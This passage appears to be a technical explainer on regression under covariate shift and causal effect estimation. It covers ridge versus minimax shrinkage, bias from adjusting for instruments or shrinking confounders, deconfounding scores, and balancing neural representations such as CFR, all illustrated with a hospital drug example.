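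Minimax can improve on ridge by much more when there are many features. Lei and colleagues construct an example with d features in which the worst-case error of ridge, even with its best penalty, exceeds that of minimax by a factor that grows like d^(1/4). They also show that when source and target vary along the same directions, or the target varies along only one, the worst-case error of their estimator is at most 25% above that of any estimator, linear or not. When the directions differ, the best linear estimator has no simple formula but can be computed efficiently.

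Their simulations had 2,000 source observations and 50 features. The minimax estimator beat ridge, and its advantage tended to grow as the source and target became less alike. They drew the true coefficients at random, equally in all directions. By their own result, no linear estimator with fixed settings can beat a correctly tuned ridge on average under those conditions, so the advantage is a little surprising. They tuned the methods on 200 labelled observations from the target, which may account for part of the difference. An analyst in the hospital example wouldn't have outcomes from the target group to tune on.

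Ridge mainly shrinks the influence of features that are rare in the source, while minimax mainly shrinks the influence of features that matter little in the target, so neither rule depends on uneven distribution alone. Men on A are rare in the source and common in the target, so the first consideration favors more shrinkage and the second favors less.

### When the best penalty is negative

When there are more features than patients, the best ridge penalty can be negative, in which case inflating the estimates works better than shrinking them.

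This is possible because such a model already shrinks its coefficients without any penalty. Many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and ridge with λ = 0 selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. If there are 1.5 features per patient and the features vary equally in all directions, the data cover only two thirds of the directions, and the estimate recovers on average two thirds of each true coefficient. A negative penalty can cancel some of this shrinkage, but it also makes the estimate noisier. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) attributes a similar effect to many weak directions, which together act like a positive penalty on the strong ones.

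Patil and colleagues work out when this happens under covariate shift. Their results are for large datasets, with φ features per patient.

| Features per patient | Further conditions | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | None | Zero or positive |
| More than 1 | The target varies equally in all directions | Positive |
| More than 1 | The source varies equally in all directions, and the target varies mainly along strong effects | Negative, if the noise is low enough |

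For the last row, let β be the true coefficients, Σ₀ the matrix of the target's variances and covariances, and v the target's average variance per direction. The best penalty is negative if

β′Σ₀β > v × (β′β + (φ/(φ − 1))³σ²)

The left side is large when the target varies most along the directions with strong effects. Noise makes a negative penalty less likely to be best, especially when φ is only a little above 1. In one of their simulations, φ is 1.5 and σ² is 0.01, and the noise variance is multiplied by 27. The left side is then about 0.83 and the right side about 0.77, so the condition holds, and the best penalty is indeed negative. If the noise variance were 0.02, the condition would fail.

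They also tried ridge regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where the task was to predict each digit's value. The best penalty was 1.03 with no shift, 0.48 when they removed the 4s from the test images, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) reviews other work in which the best penalty is zero or negative, depending on where the strong effects lie and how much the model already shrinks.

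If the relation between features and outcome changes, a negative penalty can be best even with fewer features than patients. Patil and colleagues give an example in which every effect is twice as large in the target as in the source. Inflating the estimates makes sense there, but an analyst with only source outcomes couldn't know that the effects were larger in the target.

Most medical datasets have more patients than features, so the first row of the table applies to them. Under covariate shift, their best single penalty is never negative, although it may be very close to zero if the effects are strong. A negative penalty also wouldn't be a sensible response to having only four men, because it inflates estimates most in the directions where the source data vary least, and those estimates are already the noisiest.

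### What newer minimax results add

Lei and colleagues showed that, when source and target vary along different directions, their estimator was the best linear one in the worst case, but they did not show that a nonlinear method couldn't do much better. In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on the worst-case error of every possible estimator, for any pair of source and target covariances, and give an estimator that reaches it up to a constant factor. Their estimator applies a linear transformation to the ordinary estimate from the source, so in this setting partial use of the features is about as good as any more elaborate method.

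Liu and colleagues also let the analyst set different limits for different effects. This matters in the medication example, where a researcher may have good reason to think that the sex difference is small but the effect of kidney function is large. The analyst must know how the features vary in both groups, but can learn this for the target group from records of the patients who need predictions, without their outcomes.

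They then ask how close common training methods come to this optimum. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, repeatedly adjusts the coefficients using one or a few examples at a time. Starting from zero, it learns the coefficients well in directions with large source variation and leaves the others near zero, in effect keeping nearly all of some features and dropping the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that this method is close to optimal for a fairly wide class of shifts, and that adding momentum, which carries part of each adjustment into the next, widens the class.

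Shrinking a feature's influence can also delay learning. Suppose the source variation of the i-th direction is 1/i², and the target task needs accurate coefficients for the first 10 directions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the target error hardly falls until the source contains about 1,000 (10³) examples, then drops quickly. Until that point, the model looks cautious about the directions that vary less in the source only because it hasn't learned them yet.

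All of these results assume a linear relation. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, assumes only that the outcome doesn't change too abruptly as the features change. What matters then is how much of the target lies where source data are sparse. Zamolodtchikov measures this with a transfer function, the average over the target of

1/p(x)^γ

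where p(x) is the density of the source at x. If much of the target lies where p(x) is tiny, this average becomes infinite even for a small γ. The largest γ for which it stays finite, γ*, limits how fast the error can fall.

Suppose there is one feature, such as time since diagnosis, and the outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of it. If the feature has a bounded range and there is no covariate shift, the expected squared error falls like n^(−2/3), so halving it takes 2.8 times as much data. If the feature instead follows an exponential distribution in both groups, but its average is twice as high in the target, then γ* is 1/2, the error falls like n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much data. If the average is four times as high in the target, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. These rates ignore logarithmic factors.

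The estimator that achieves these rates predicts from the outcomes of nearby source observations and chooses separately at each point how many to use. Like choosing c for the four men, this balances noise against bias according to how much local evidence there is.

Zamolodtchikov also shows that a modest number of outcomes from the target can help more than either dataset alone would suggest. If the target's average is twice as high, with 10,000 source observations and 1,000 from the target, the squared error would be about 0.01 with either dataset alone but about 0.005 with both, ignoring constants and logarithms. The source is informative where its observations are dense, and the target observations cover the areas where they are sparse. For the hospital, collecting target observations would mean giving A to some of the men who would otherwise have taken B and recording how they do.

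## Which unevenly distributed features can safely be ignored

If one of the hospital's clinics favours drug A and another favours drug B, the clinic a patient attends will be unevenly distributed between the two drugs, just as sex is. A model estimating the effect of A can probably ignore the clinic, but it can ignore sex only if any difference in how men and women fare is due to the drug they get.

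The result of leaving out a feature therefore depends on whether the feature affects which treatment patients get and whether it affects their outcome other than through that treatment. The table applies to features measured before treatment, when the aim is to estimate the treatment's average effect.

| Role | Affects treatment? | Affects outcome by another route? | Bias if dropped | Variance if dropped |
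|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Yes | No | None added, and existing bias usually falls | Falls |
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Usually rises | Falls if it mainly predicts treatment, rises if it mainly predicts the outcome |
| Outcome-only predictor | No | Yes | None | Rises |
| Irrelevant feature | No | No | None | Falls slightly |

Only instruments and confounders are uneven between the groups, apart from differences due to chance or to correlations with other features. Features that predict only the outcome are worth keeping because they explain some of the noise in it. If one of them explains half the variance in health scores, leaving it out roughly doubles the variance of the estimated effect. The simulation study *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference* supports adjusting for every cause of the outcome, at least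 when the models are correct and overlap holds.

### Dropping an instrument

Suppose two clinics each treat 1,000 patients with drug A or drug B, and half of the patients at each clinic are frail. The first clinic gives A to 475 of its 500 robust patients and 425 of its 500 frail ones. The second gives A to 75 robust patients and 25 frail ones. Everyone else gets B. Robust patients score 20 points higher than frail ones on either drug, but the records don't show who is frail.

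Across both clinics, 55% of patients on A are robust, compared with 45% on B, so A looks 2 points better than it is. Adjusting for the clinic, by comparing patients within each one, raises this bias to 5.6 points because the imbalance is larger within each clinic. In the first clinic, 53% of patients on A are robust, compared with 25% on B, and in the second the figures are 75% and 47%.

This happens because most of the variation in treatment came from the clinic, which is unrelated to frailty. Once the analyst holds the clinic fixed, frailty accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) explains that the study is more like a randomised experiment when the analyst does not adjust for the clinic.

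Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the factor for a linear model. Let T be the treatment, Z the instrument, U the unmeasured confounder and Y the outcome, all with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Z and U be independent:

T = aZ + bU + noise

Y = τT + gU + noise

Regressing Y on T alone gives a slope of τ + gb, so the bias is gb. Adjusting for Z amounts to regressing Y on T − aZ, the part of the treatment that the instrument doesn't explain. This part has a variance of 1 − a², but its covariance with U is still b. The slope is therefore

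τ + gb/(1 − a²)

In the example, the correlation a between clinic and drug is 0.8, so the clinic explains 64% of the variance in treatment and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. The factor would be about 1.3 if a were 0.5 and about 10 if a were 0.95.

Sampling variance grows by the same factor if the noise around the regression does not change, because adjustment leaves less variation in treatment for estimating the effect. If frailty had no effect and scores had a variance of 100, the variance of the estimated effect would rise from 0.20 to 0.56. Adjusting for an instrument therefore makes the estimate less precise even when there is no bias to amplify.

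Pearl shows that in nonlinear models, adjusting for an instrument can reduce bias or create it where there was none. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers* proves that adjustment still amplifies bias in a wide class of models, roughly those in which the instrument and the confounder each affect treatment in a consistent direction.

A feature with a small effect on the outcome is a confounder by definition, but it can behave like an instrument. In one example in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for such a feature increased the bias by about 65%, even though it removed the confounding due to that feature. Pearl gives the condition for a linear model. If Z also affects the outcome directly, with a coefficient h that pushes the same way as the other bias, adjusting for Z reduces the total bias only if

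h ≥ a × gb/(1 − a²)

If a is 0.8 and gb is 0.15, h must be at least 0.33. The better a feature predicts treatment, the more it has to matter for the outcome before adjusting for it helps.

### Dropping or shrinking a confounder

Now suppose men score 10 points lower than women on either drug. Sex is then a confounder, because men make up 2% of the patients on A and 66% of those on B.

Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let β be the effect of X on the score, here −10. To adjust for sex, a model subtracts βX from each score and compares the averages of the two groups. If it has shrunk the coefficient to cβ, it leaves (1 − c)βX in each score. The estimated treatment effect is then biased by

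(1 − c)β × (mean of X on A − mean of X on B)

The difference in means is −0.645.

| Share of the sex effect the model uses (c) | Bias in favour of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points |
| 0.29 | 4.6 points |
| 0 | 6.4 points |

A share of 0.29 was best in the previous section's example, which had a different set of 100 patients on A, four of them men, but it produces a large bias at the hospital. The earlier example estimated how men fare on A, and only those four men provided evidence about that. Here the hospital is estimating a sex difference that is the same on both drugs, so it can learn from the 495 men and 250 women on B. With a score variance of 100, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.76 points, which leaves little noise for shrinkage to remove.

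Ignoring sex altogether would reduce the variance of the estimated treatment effect from 0.77 to 0.53. This reduction outweighs the squared bias only if men and women differ by less than 0.76 points. *Robust inference on the average treatment effect* (2018) notes that removing true confounders often helps in finite samples if they produce extreme propensity scores. In the hospital, removing sex would help only if it were a very weak confounder.

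### When a penalty creates the bias

A penalty can shrink a known confounder's estimated effect by half, which few analysts would do deliberately. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, call this regularization-induced confounding.

Suppose a ridge regression penalises the features' coefficients but not the treatment's. With a single confounder, the regression again keeps, on average, a share of the confounder's effect of the form S/(S + λ), but S is now the confounder's sum of squares within the two treatment groups. If the confounder is more uneven between the groups, less of its variation lies within them, so S is smaller and the regression keeps less of its effect. The difference in means is also larger, so both parts of the bias formula increase the bias.

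The regression may still fit the data well, because the treatment coefficient can absorb what the shrunken features no longer explain. Good predictive accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the treatment effect. The size of the bias depends on the confounders' true effects, which the analyst doesn't know.

Hahn and colleagues simulated 100 observations with 30 features and a continuous treatment. They compared ordinary regression with naive shrinkage, which penalises only the outcome model, and with a method that shrinks the treatment and outcome models separately. Each cell gives the mean squared error, followed by how often the 95% interval contained the true effect.

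| Share of treatment variance due to the features | Ordinary regression | Naive shrinkage | Separate shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004, 95% | 0.004, 90% | 0.004, 94% |
| 50% | 0.007, 95% | 0.012, 75% | 0.007, 96% |
| 90% | 0.035, 95% | 0.239, 23% | 0.029, 97% |

In the last row, the true effect was 0.71, but naive shrinkage gave 0.26 on average.

The remedy uses two equations, each with its own shrinkage. The first predicts the treatment from the features. The second predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment residual, which is the actual treatment minus the predicted one. The residual is roughly unrelated to the features, so shrinking their coefficients in the second equation hardly changes the estimated treatment effect. This depends on predicting the treatment reasonably well. With only 50 observations and the strongest confounding, the remedy still had a bias of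 −0.08, compared with −0.54 for naive shrinkage.

The problem also appears in real data. Hahn and colleagues reanalysed a well-known dataset on legal abortion and crime in US states. With 66 control variables, ordinary regression and separate shrinkage both gave a clearly negative effect on violent crime, while naive shrinkage gave a clearly positive one. (With 176 controls, neither of the first two methods found a clear effect, so this isn't good evidence about abortion and crime.)

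Flexible models have the same weakness. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017) simulated a heart drug that doctors gave mainly to patients who would do badly without it. The 95% intervals from a standard tree model contained the true effect only 65% of the time. Adding the estimated propensity score as a feature raised this to 95%.

Their full method, the Bayesian causal forest, also models how outcomes without the treatment vary with the features separately from how the treatment's effect varies with them. It shrinks the second part more strongly, toward the same effect for everyone. In the hospital, an analyst could then adjust almost fully for men's lower scores on both drugs while still being cautious about whether men respond differently to A. That seems a better reading of "conservative use" than shrinking every estimate that involves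 sex.

### Selection rules that use the outcome

A feature causes confounding only if it is related to both treatment and outcome, so a selection rule needs to consider both. Ertefaie, Asgharian and Stephens (2017), in *Variable Selection in Causal Inference using a Simultaneous Penalization Method*, warn that selecting features using only the treatment model or only the outcome model can omit confounders or include features that inflate the variance.

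The outcome-adaptive lasso, introduced by Shortreed and Ertefaie, first fits an outcome model and then uses its coefficients to decide which features belong in the propensity model. The penalty on feature j in the propensity model is proportional to

1/|αⱼ|^γ

where αⱼ is the feature's estimated coefficient in the outcome model and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a feature with an outcome coefficient of 0.1 gets 100 times the penalty of a feature with a coefficient of 1. In large samples, and under its assumptions, the method keeps confounders and outcome-only predictors and drops the rest. It requires suitable models of both treatment and outcome, and the records must include every confounder.

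*Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* (Choi and Brookhart, 2025) tested it on simulated data with 500 patients and 20 features, two of them strong instruments. The paper also tested stable balancing weights, which are the least variable weights that make the features' averages similar across the groups. Choosing these weights doesn't involve working out any feature's role. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect.

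| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders and outcome-only predictors, chosen with perfect knowledge | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| The same features plus the two instruments | 0.076 | 0.306 |
| All 20 features | 0.086 | 0.385 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| Stable balancing weights | 0.042 | 0.067 |

The lasso removed only part of the damage from the instruments, and it performed worse when features were correlated. *Reader reaction to "Outcome-adaptive lasso"* (Baldé, Yang and Lefebvre, 2023) also identifies this potential weakness. With correlated features, the balancing weights outperformed even the model built with perfect knowledge of every feature's role. That model still had many extreme propensity scores, so knowing these roles doesn't guarantee good overlap.

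Features that strongly predict treatment but only weakly affect the outcome are harder for any shrinkage method to handle. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) describes how shrinkage can remove these weak confounders and bias the estimate even when the model is correct. Removing one may cause little bias, but the biases from removing several can add up if they are in the same direction.

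### Prognostic and deconfounding scores

An analyst can combine features into a score and adjust for that instead of selecting features. The prognostic score, for example, is a patient's expected outcome under one treatment, given their features. Instruments don't affect this score because they don't change that expected outcome.

To estimate how patients on A would have fared on B, the hospital can learn this prognostic score from the 745 patients on B. But to predict how patients on B would fare on A, it needs a score for outcomes on A, and the five men on A are too few to learn reliably whether that score should include sex.

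*Deconfounding Scores* (D'Amour and Franks, 2021) defines a broader class that includes any summary of the features that gives the same average treatment effect as adjusting for all of them. Propensity scores and prognostic scores both qualify, as do others in between. A score is sufficient for predicting outcomes in the target group if, among patients with the same score, the expected outcome and the density ratio are uncorrelated. The score can then discard information about who gets the treatment without adding bias.

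*Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) measures poor overlap by the average squared density ratio in the source group, which is 1 if the groups are identical. For sex in the hospital it is 22.6, and dividing the 255 patients on A by 22.6 gives the effective sample size of 11 calculated earlier.

They prove that replacing the features with any summary never makes this measure worse, and that the resulting bias is at most

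√(variance in expected outcome that the summary discards) × √(reduction in the overlap measure)

If men score 10 points lower on A and the hospital ignores sex, the first factor is 1.39, because there are so few men in the source, and the second is √21.6, or 4.65. Their product, 6.4 points, is exactly the error in predicting what the 745 patients would have scored on average if they had taken A. If sex had no effect on scores, the first factor would be zero, and the hospital could ignore sex without causing any error, however unevenly it was distributed.

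For normally distributed features and a common family of models, Clivio and colleagues show that the prognostic score has the best overlap and the propensity score the worst among a class of linear deconfounding scores. But better overlap helps only if the score is accurate. They simulated 500 observations with 1,000 features and poor overlap, and estimated a treatment effect whose true value was zero. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error after regression adjustment for each score. The treatment model suited the data in both columns.

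| Adjusted for | Suitable outcome model | Unsuitable outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.26 | 5.16 |
| Estimated propensity score | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| A score midway between the two | 0.46 | 3.65 |
| Estimated prognostic score | 0.89 | 4.86 |

The midway score did best when both models were suitable, probably because it combined information from both. When the outcome model was unsuitable, the propensity score was much safer.

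An analyst with real data may struggle to tell which column applies. Van Veen (2024) points out in *Empirical Analysis of Confounding Bias in Feature Representations* that directly measuring the bias from a score requires both potential outcomes for each patient, which only simulated data provide. Analysts can instead estimate the bias from models of the treatment and outcome, but errors in those models can hide it.

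### Why data alone can't identify an instrument

Suppose a regression of health scores on treatment and clinic, with all three variables scaled to a variance of 1, gives a coefficient of 0.42 for the treatment and −0.33 for the clinic. Two different explanations fit these results, so it isn't obvious that the clinic affects the outcome or that the analyst should keep it in the regression.

In the first, there is no unmeasured confounder. The treatment's true effect is 0.42, and patients at the clinic that favours A do worse for other reasons, such as poorer nursing. The clinic is therefore a confounder, and leaving it out would wrongly reduce the estimated effect to 0.15.

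In the second, the treatment does nothing and the clinic is a pure instrument, with a = 0.8. An unmeasured confounder creates a bias of 0.15, and adjusting for the clinic increases it to 0.42. The clinic's coefficient is −0.33 only because patients who got A despite attending the clinic that favours B tend to differ in the unmeasured confounder. The unadjusted estimate of 0.15 is therefore closer to the true effect of zero.

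If the variables are normally distributed, the two explanations imply exactly the same distribution of the recorded data, so a larger sample wouldn't help tell them apart. Pearl notes more generally that, with a continuous treatment and an unmeasured confounder, the data can't distinguish an instrument from a confounder. Under the second explanation, the instrument would have a coefficient of −0.33, so the outcome-adaptive lasso would tend to keep it, even though keeping it would amplify bias.

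Small samples create the opposite problem. With only five men, the estimated effect of sex on outcomes under A may be close to zero even if the true difference is several points, so a near-zero estimate doesn't establish that sex is an instrument.

An analyst therefore needs to know how treatment was assigned and how the outcome arises to justify calling a feature an instrument. For example, the analyst might know that an administrator sent patients to the two clinics at random and that the clinics differ only in the drug they favour. Pearl wrote partly against the common advice to adjust for anything that predicts treatment, and quotes the statistician Donald Rubin, who called leaving out observed features "non-scientific ad hockery". How much it matters whether the analyst adjusts for an instrument depends on what the records omit. If they include every confounder, the only harm from also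 adjusting for an instrument is higher variance.

When a feature's role is uncertain, wrongly adjusting for it and wrongly leaving it out can do very unequal harm. Sex explains about 32% of the variance in who gets A at the hospital. If sex were an instrument, adjusting for it would multiply the estimate's variance and any remaining bias by about 1.5. If it were a confounder with an effect of 10 points, leaving it out would create a bias of 6.4 points. The hospital should probably adjust for sex unless it suspects a large unmeasured bias. The case for dropping a feature is stronger if the feature almost determines the treatment and there is good reason to think it affects the outcome only through the treatment.

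An analyst who knows that a feature is an instrument can use it to detect hidden confounding. In the two-clinic example, adjusting for the clinic increases the apparent benefit of A by 3.6 points. If the clinic is a true instrument, this change is a sign that the records omit a confounder. In a linear model, the analyst can also calculate the size of the original bias. Adjustment multiplied that bias by 2.8, so the increase of 3.6 points is 1.8 times the original bias, which was therefore 2 points.

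## Learning features that look alike in both groups

An analyst who can't decide every feature's role in advance can let training adjust how much the model uses each one. Johansson and colleagues proposed this in 2016, in the paper that contains the medication example. Their model converts a patient's raw features into a representation, the set of transformed features it predicts from. The training objective includes a balancing penalty, which grows with the difference between the two groups' distributions of representations. Relying heavily on sex makes the hospital's two drug groups look very different, so the penalty is large. Training keeps that reliance only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty.

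### The objective, term by term

Let Φ(xᵢ) be the representation of patient i, tᵢ the drug the patient took (1 for A, 0 for B) and yᵢ the observed outcome. The function h predicts an outcome from a representation and a drug. Training chooses Φ and h to minimise

average of |h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ) − yᵢ| + α × discrepancy + γ × average of |h(Φ(xᵢ), 1 − tᵢ) − yⱼ₍ᵢ₎|

The analyst sets α and γ, which control how much the last two terms count.

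The first average is the usual measure of fit. It compares each patient's predicted outcome on the drug they took with their actual outcome.

The discrepancy measures imbalance using the average squared difference between two models' predictions. This average is calculated once on the observed pairs of patient and drug, and again with every patient's drug swapped. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two averages that any two models of the kind being fitted can produce. For example, if two models differ by 10 points for men on A and agree about everyone else, their average squared difference in the hospital is 0.5 on the observed pairs and 49.5 on the swapped ones. The observed data therefore hardly distinguish the two models, even though they give very different answers to the what-if question. A representation that contained no information about sex would rule out such pairs of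 models.

The last average uses patient j(i), the patient on the other drug who is most similar to patient i. It pulls the prediction for patient i on the other drug toward that neighbour's outcome. If the similarity measure gives sex enough importance, the neighbour of a man on B is one of the five men on A, and each of those five outcomes is used in place of about 99 missing ones. If it gives sex little importance, the neighbour is probably a woman, and the term pulls men's predictions toward women's outcomes. The method finds the neighbours once, from the raw features, so changing the representation doesn't change them.

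Once training has settled on a representation, a ridge regression of the observed outcomes on the representation and the drug gives the final predictions.

### How an unbalanced feature loses weight

In the linear version of the method, the representation is the raw features, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, which tends to push some of them to zero.

For linear models, the discrepancy has a simple formula. Let p be the share of patients on A, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the patients on A and on B. With v = pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀, the discrepancy is

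|p − ½| + √((p − ½)² + ‖v‖²)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If the groups are the same size, this is half the distance between the two groups' averages. With two features, it is

½ √(w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂²)

where w is a feature's weight and d is the difference between its averages in the two groups.

Suppose 100 patients took A and 100 took B. Men make up 10% of the patients on A and 90% of those on B, while patients with weak kidneys make up 45% of those on A and 55% of those on B. If the analyst codes each feature as +1 or −1, the differences in means are 1.6 for sex and 0.2 for kidney function. The discrepancy is 0.40 when the features have equal weights and falls to 0.10 when all the weight moves to kidney function.

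A small weight matters only because the ridge penalty makes it costly to undo with a larger coefficient. Halving a feature's weight quadruples its effective penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and have an average squared value of 1 before weighting, then by the earlier ridge formula the share of a feature's effect that survives is

w²/(w² + λ)

The table uses λ = 0.05 and assumes that sex and kidney function are uncorrelated and that each shifts the outcome by 1 unit in either direction. To keep the arithmetic short, it also sets γ = 0 and α = 1, measures the loss of fit by squared error, and omits the drug from the regression, assuming the drug has no effect.

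| Weight on sex | Weight on kidney function | Share of sex effect kept | Share of kidney effect kept | Loss of fit | Discrepancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 76% | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 64% | 91% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 44% | 93% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 17% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
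| 0 | 1 | 0% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Without the balancing penalty, the best weights are equal. With it, the best weight on sex is about 0.33, and the model uses 69% of the sex effect. If the sex effect were three times as large, the best weight on sex would be 0.64 without the penalty and 0.56 with it, and the penalized model would use 86% of the effect. So the method partly protects strong predictors, as long as α is moderate. In a model that includes the drug, the drug's coefficient would absorb part of the lost sex effect, which is the bias the previous section described for shrunken confounders.

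This caution differs from the caution ridge regression provides when data are scarce, because the discrepancy doesn't depend on the number of patients. If the study had 100,000 patients on each drug, with the same proportions of men, researchers could estimate the effect of sex almost perfectly, but the penalty on using sex would be just as large.

The linear formula also behaves oddly when the groups differ in size, because v then compares totals instead of averages. A feature that marks women records the same fact as one that marks men, but the two affect v differently. At the hospital, 250 women took each drug, so the feature that marks women adds nothing to v. The feature that marks men adds a lot, because 5 men took A and 495 took B.

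### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem behind the method compares two ridge regressions on the same representation. One uses the observed outcomes and the other uses the counterfactual ones. The theorem limits the gap between the errors of these two regressions. The square of that gap is at most a constant times the sum of

- the discrepancy, and
- the average error of the single linear model that best fits the observed and counterfactual outcomes together.

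The constant is smaller when the regressions use a larger ridge penalty.

The analyst can calculate the discrepancy, which depends only on features and treatments, but can't measure the error of the joint fit, because it includes the counterfactual outcomes. Johansson and colleagues describe a case in which this error must be small, when the representation has more dimensions than there are patients and the treatment changes every patient's outcome by nearly the same amount, but they can't control the error in general.

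They therefore replace each missing outcome with the nearest neighbour's observed one, which produces the γ term of the objective. This adds a correction equal to the average distance to those neighbours multiplied by the fastest rate at which outcomes can change with the features. The correction doesn't depend on the representation, so training can ignore it. But the rate is unknown too, and the distances are long when overlap is poor, so an analyst can't say how large the guaranteed limit is on a real dataset.

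A small gap also doesn't mean that either regression is good. In *Estimating individual treatment effect*, Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016) acknowledged that the earlier theorem is "not at all informative" about a representation's absolute quality.

### The 2016 experiments

Johansson and colleagues tested a linear version, which learns feature weights, and two neural networks. For the networks, they dropped the nearest-neighbour term because it didn't improve the results, and they trained the representation and the predictor together.

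One test used the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised study of child care and home visits for premature infants. To turn it into a test of causal methods, the statistician Jennifer Hill had removed all treated children with non-white mothers, leaving 139 treated and 608 untreated children with 25 features each. Race is not among the features, but several are correlated with it, so overlap is poor by design. The outcomes are simulated from the recorded features, which guarantees ignorability and makes the true effects known. The experiment repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different outcome functions.

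The other test, News, simulated a reader's opinion of 5,000 news items viewed on a phone or a desktop computer, with 50 repetitions. The features were counts of 3,477 words. Items on certain topics were more likely to appear on the phone, and the phone also improved the reader's opinion of those topics most. Topic was therefore the most unevenly distributed aspect of the data and also determined the treatment effect.

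The table gives each method's typical (root mean squared) error in estimating the effect for an individual. Each method used the observed outcome and predicted only the missing one.

| Method | IHDP | News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Lasso, then ridge | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Balancing linear regression | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Neural network without penalty | 2.0 | 2.8 |
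| Balancing network, linear output | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Balancing network, nonlinear output | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The linear balancing method only matched a standard combination, in which the lasso selects features by setting the other coefficients to zero and ridge regression then fits a model to the selected features. The lasso does not account for balance between the groups. On the News dataset, the two methods had the same error but used different features.

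The balancing network with a nonlinear output had the lowest error on both datasets, except for the average effect, where its error was 0.3 on each dataset and a doubly robust regression's was 0.2. The version with a linear output adds the same treatment effect to every patient's prediction, so it can't represent an effect that differs between patients.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the penalty, because the two networks also had different architectures. The ordinary one passed the features and the treatment together through four hidden layers. The balancing one processed the features alone for two layers, then added the treatment and used two more. Varying α within the balancing network isolates the penalty's effect better. On IHDP, the network's error was lowest near α = 1, and smaller values raised it little, if at all.

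Another problem is that Johansson and colleagues chose α and the other settings using the counterfactual outcomes from separate repetitions of the simulation. They did the same for the competing methods they tuned, so this doesn't obviously favour their own, but a hospital could never tune a model this way because it doesn't observe counterfactual outcomes.

The 1,000 repetitions are also not fully independent, because they all use the same children with the same treatments. *B-SLIM* (2026) notes this about its own 100 versions of IHDP. A small standard error therefore shows that a result holds across simulated outcomes, but not that it holds across different patterns of imbalance. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) finds that scores on IHDP depend strongly on the few versions in which treatment effects vary most. *Doing Great at Estimating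 CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) shows that the way the benchmark generates its outcomes favours some algorithms.

### Separate heads and better distances

Shalit and colleagues changed the architecture because the treatment's influence can get lost when it is one input among many. In the News experiment, for example, the treatment was added to a representation of 400 numbers. Their network has shared layers followed by two branches, or heads, one predicting outcomes on A and the other predicting outcomes on B. Each patient's outcome trains only the head for the drug that patient took, but all patients train the shared layers. This network is TARNet, and the version with a balancing penalty is CFR, short for counterfactual regression.

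At the hospital, the head for drug A would still learn about men from five patients. The shared layers could learn from all 500 men which features matter for health in general. This helps with men on A to the extent that the same features matter on both drugs.

The objective also weights patients so that the two drug groups count equally. Each patient on A would count 1.96 times and each patient on B 0.67 times, giving each group a total weight of 500. Unlike inverse-propensity weights, these depend only on the group, so each of the five men counts no more than a woman on A.

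CFR replaces the 2016 discrepancy with a distance between the two groups' distributions of representations, which removes the problem with unequal group sizes. For a given family of functions, the distance is the largest difference between a function's average over one group and its average over the other. The choice of family determines the distance.

- For the Wasserstein distance, the family contains every function that changes by at most 1 unit per unit of distance. The result equals the average distance one would have to move the points of one group to make it match the other.
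- For the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the family contains smooth functions of limited size, which a similarity measure called a kernel defines. In its simplest, linear form, it compares only the groups' means.

If sex is the only feature, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, the Wasserstein distance between the hospital's groups is 0.645, because matching them means moving 64.5% of one group by 1 unit. If the representation multiplies sex by 0.1, the distance falls to 0.0645, but the network loses no information, because a later layer can multiply by 10. Shalit and colleagues therefore normalise the representation, so that training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking everything at once. Training can still reduce it by shrinking one feature relative to the others. As Johansson and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper, this lowers that feature's contribution to the distance even if the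 representation keeps enough information to recover it.

The new theorem limits the actual error of the estimated effects, not just the gap between two regressions. If ignorability and overlap hold and no two patients with different features share a representation, the expected squared error is at most

2 × (error on A + error on B + K × distance − 2σ²)

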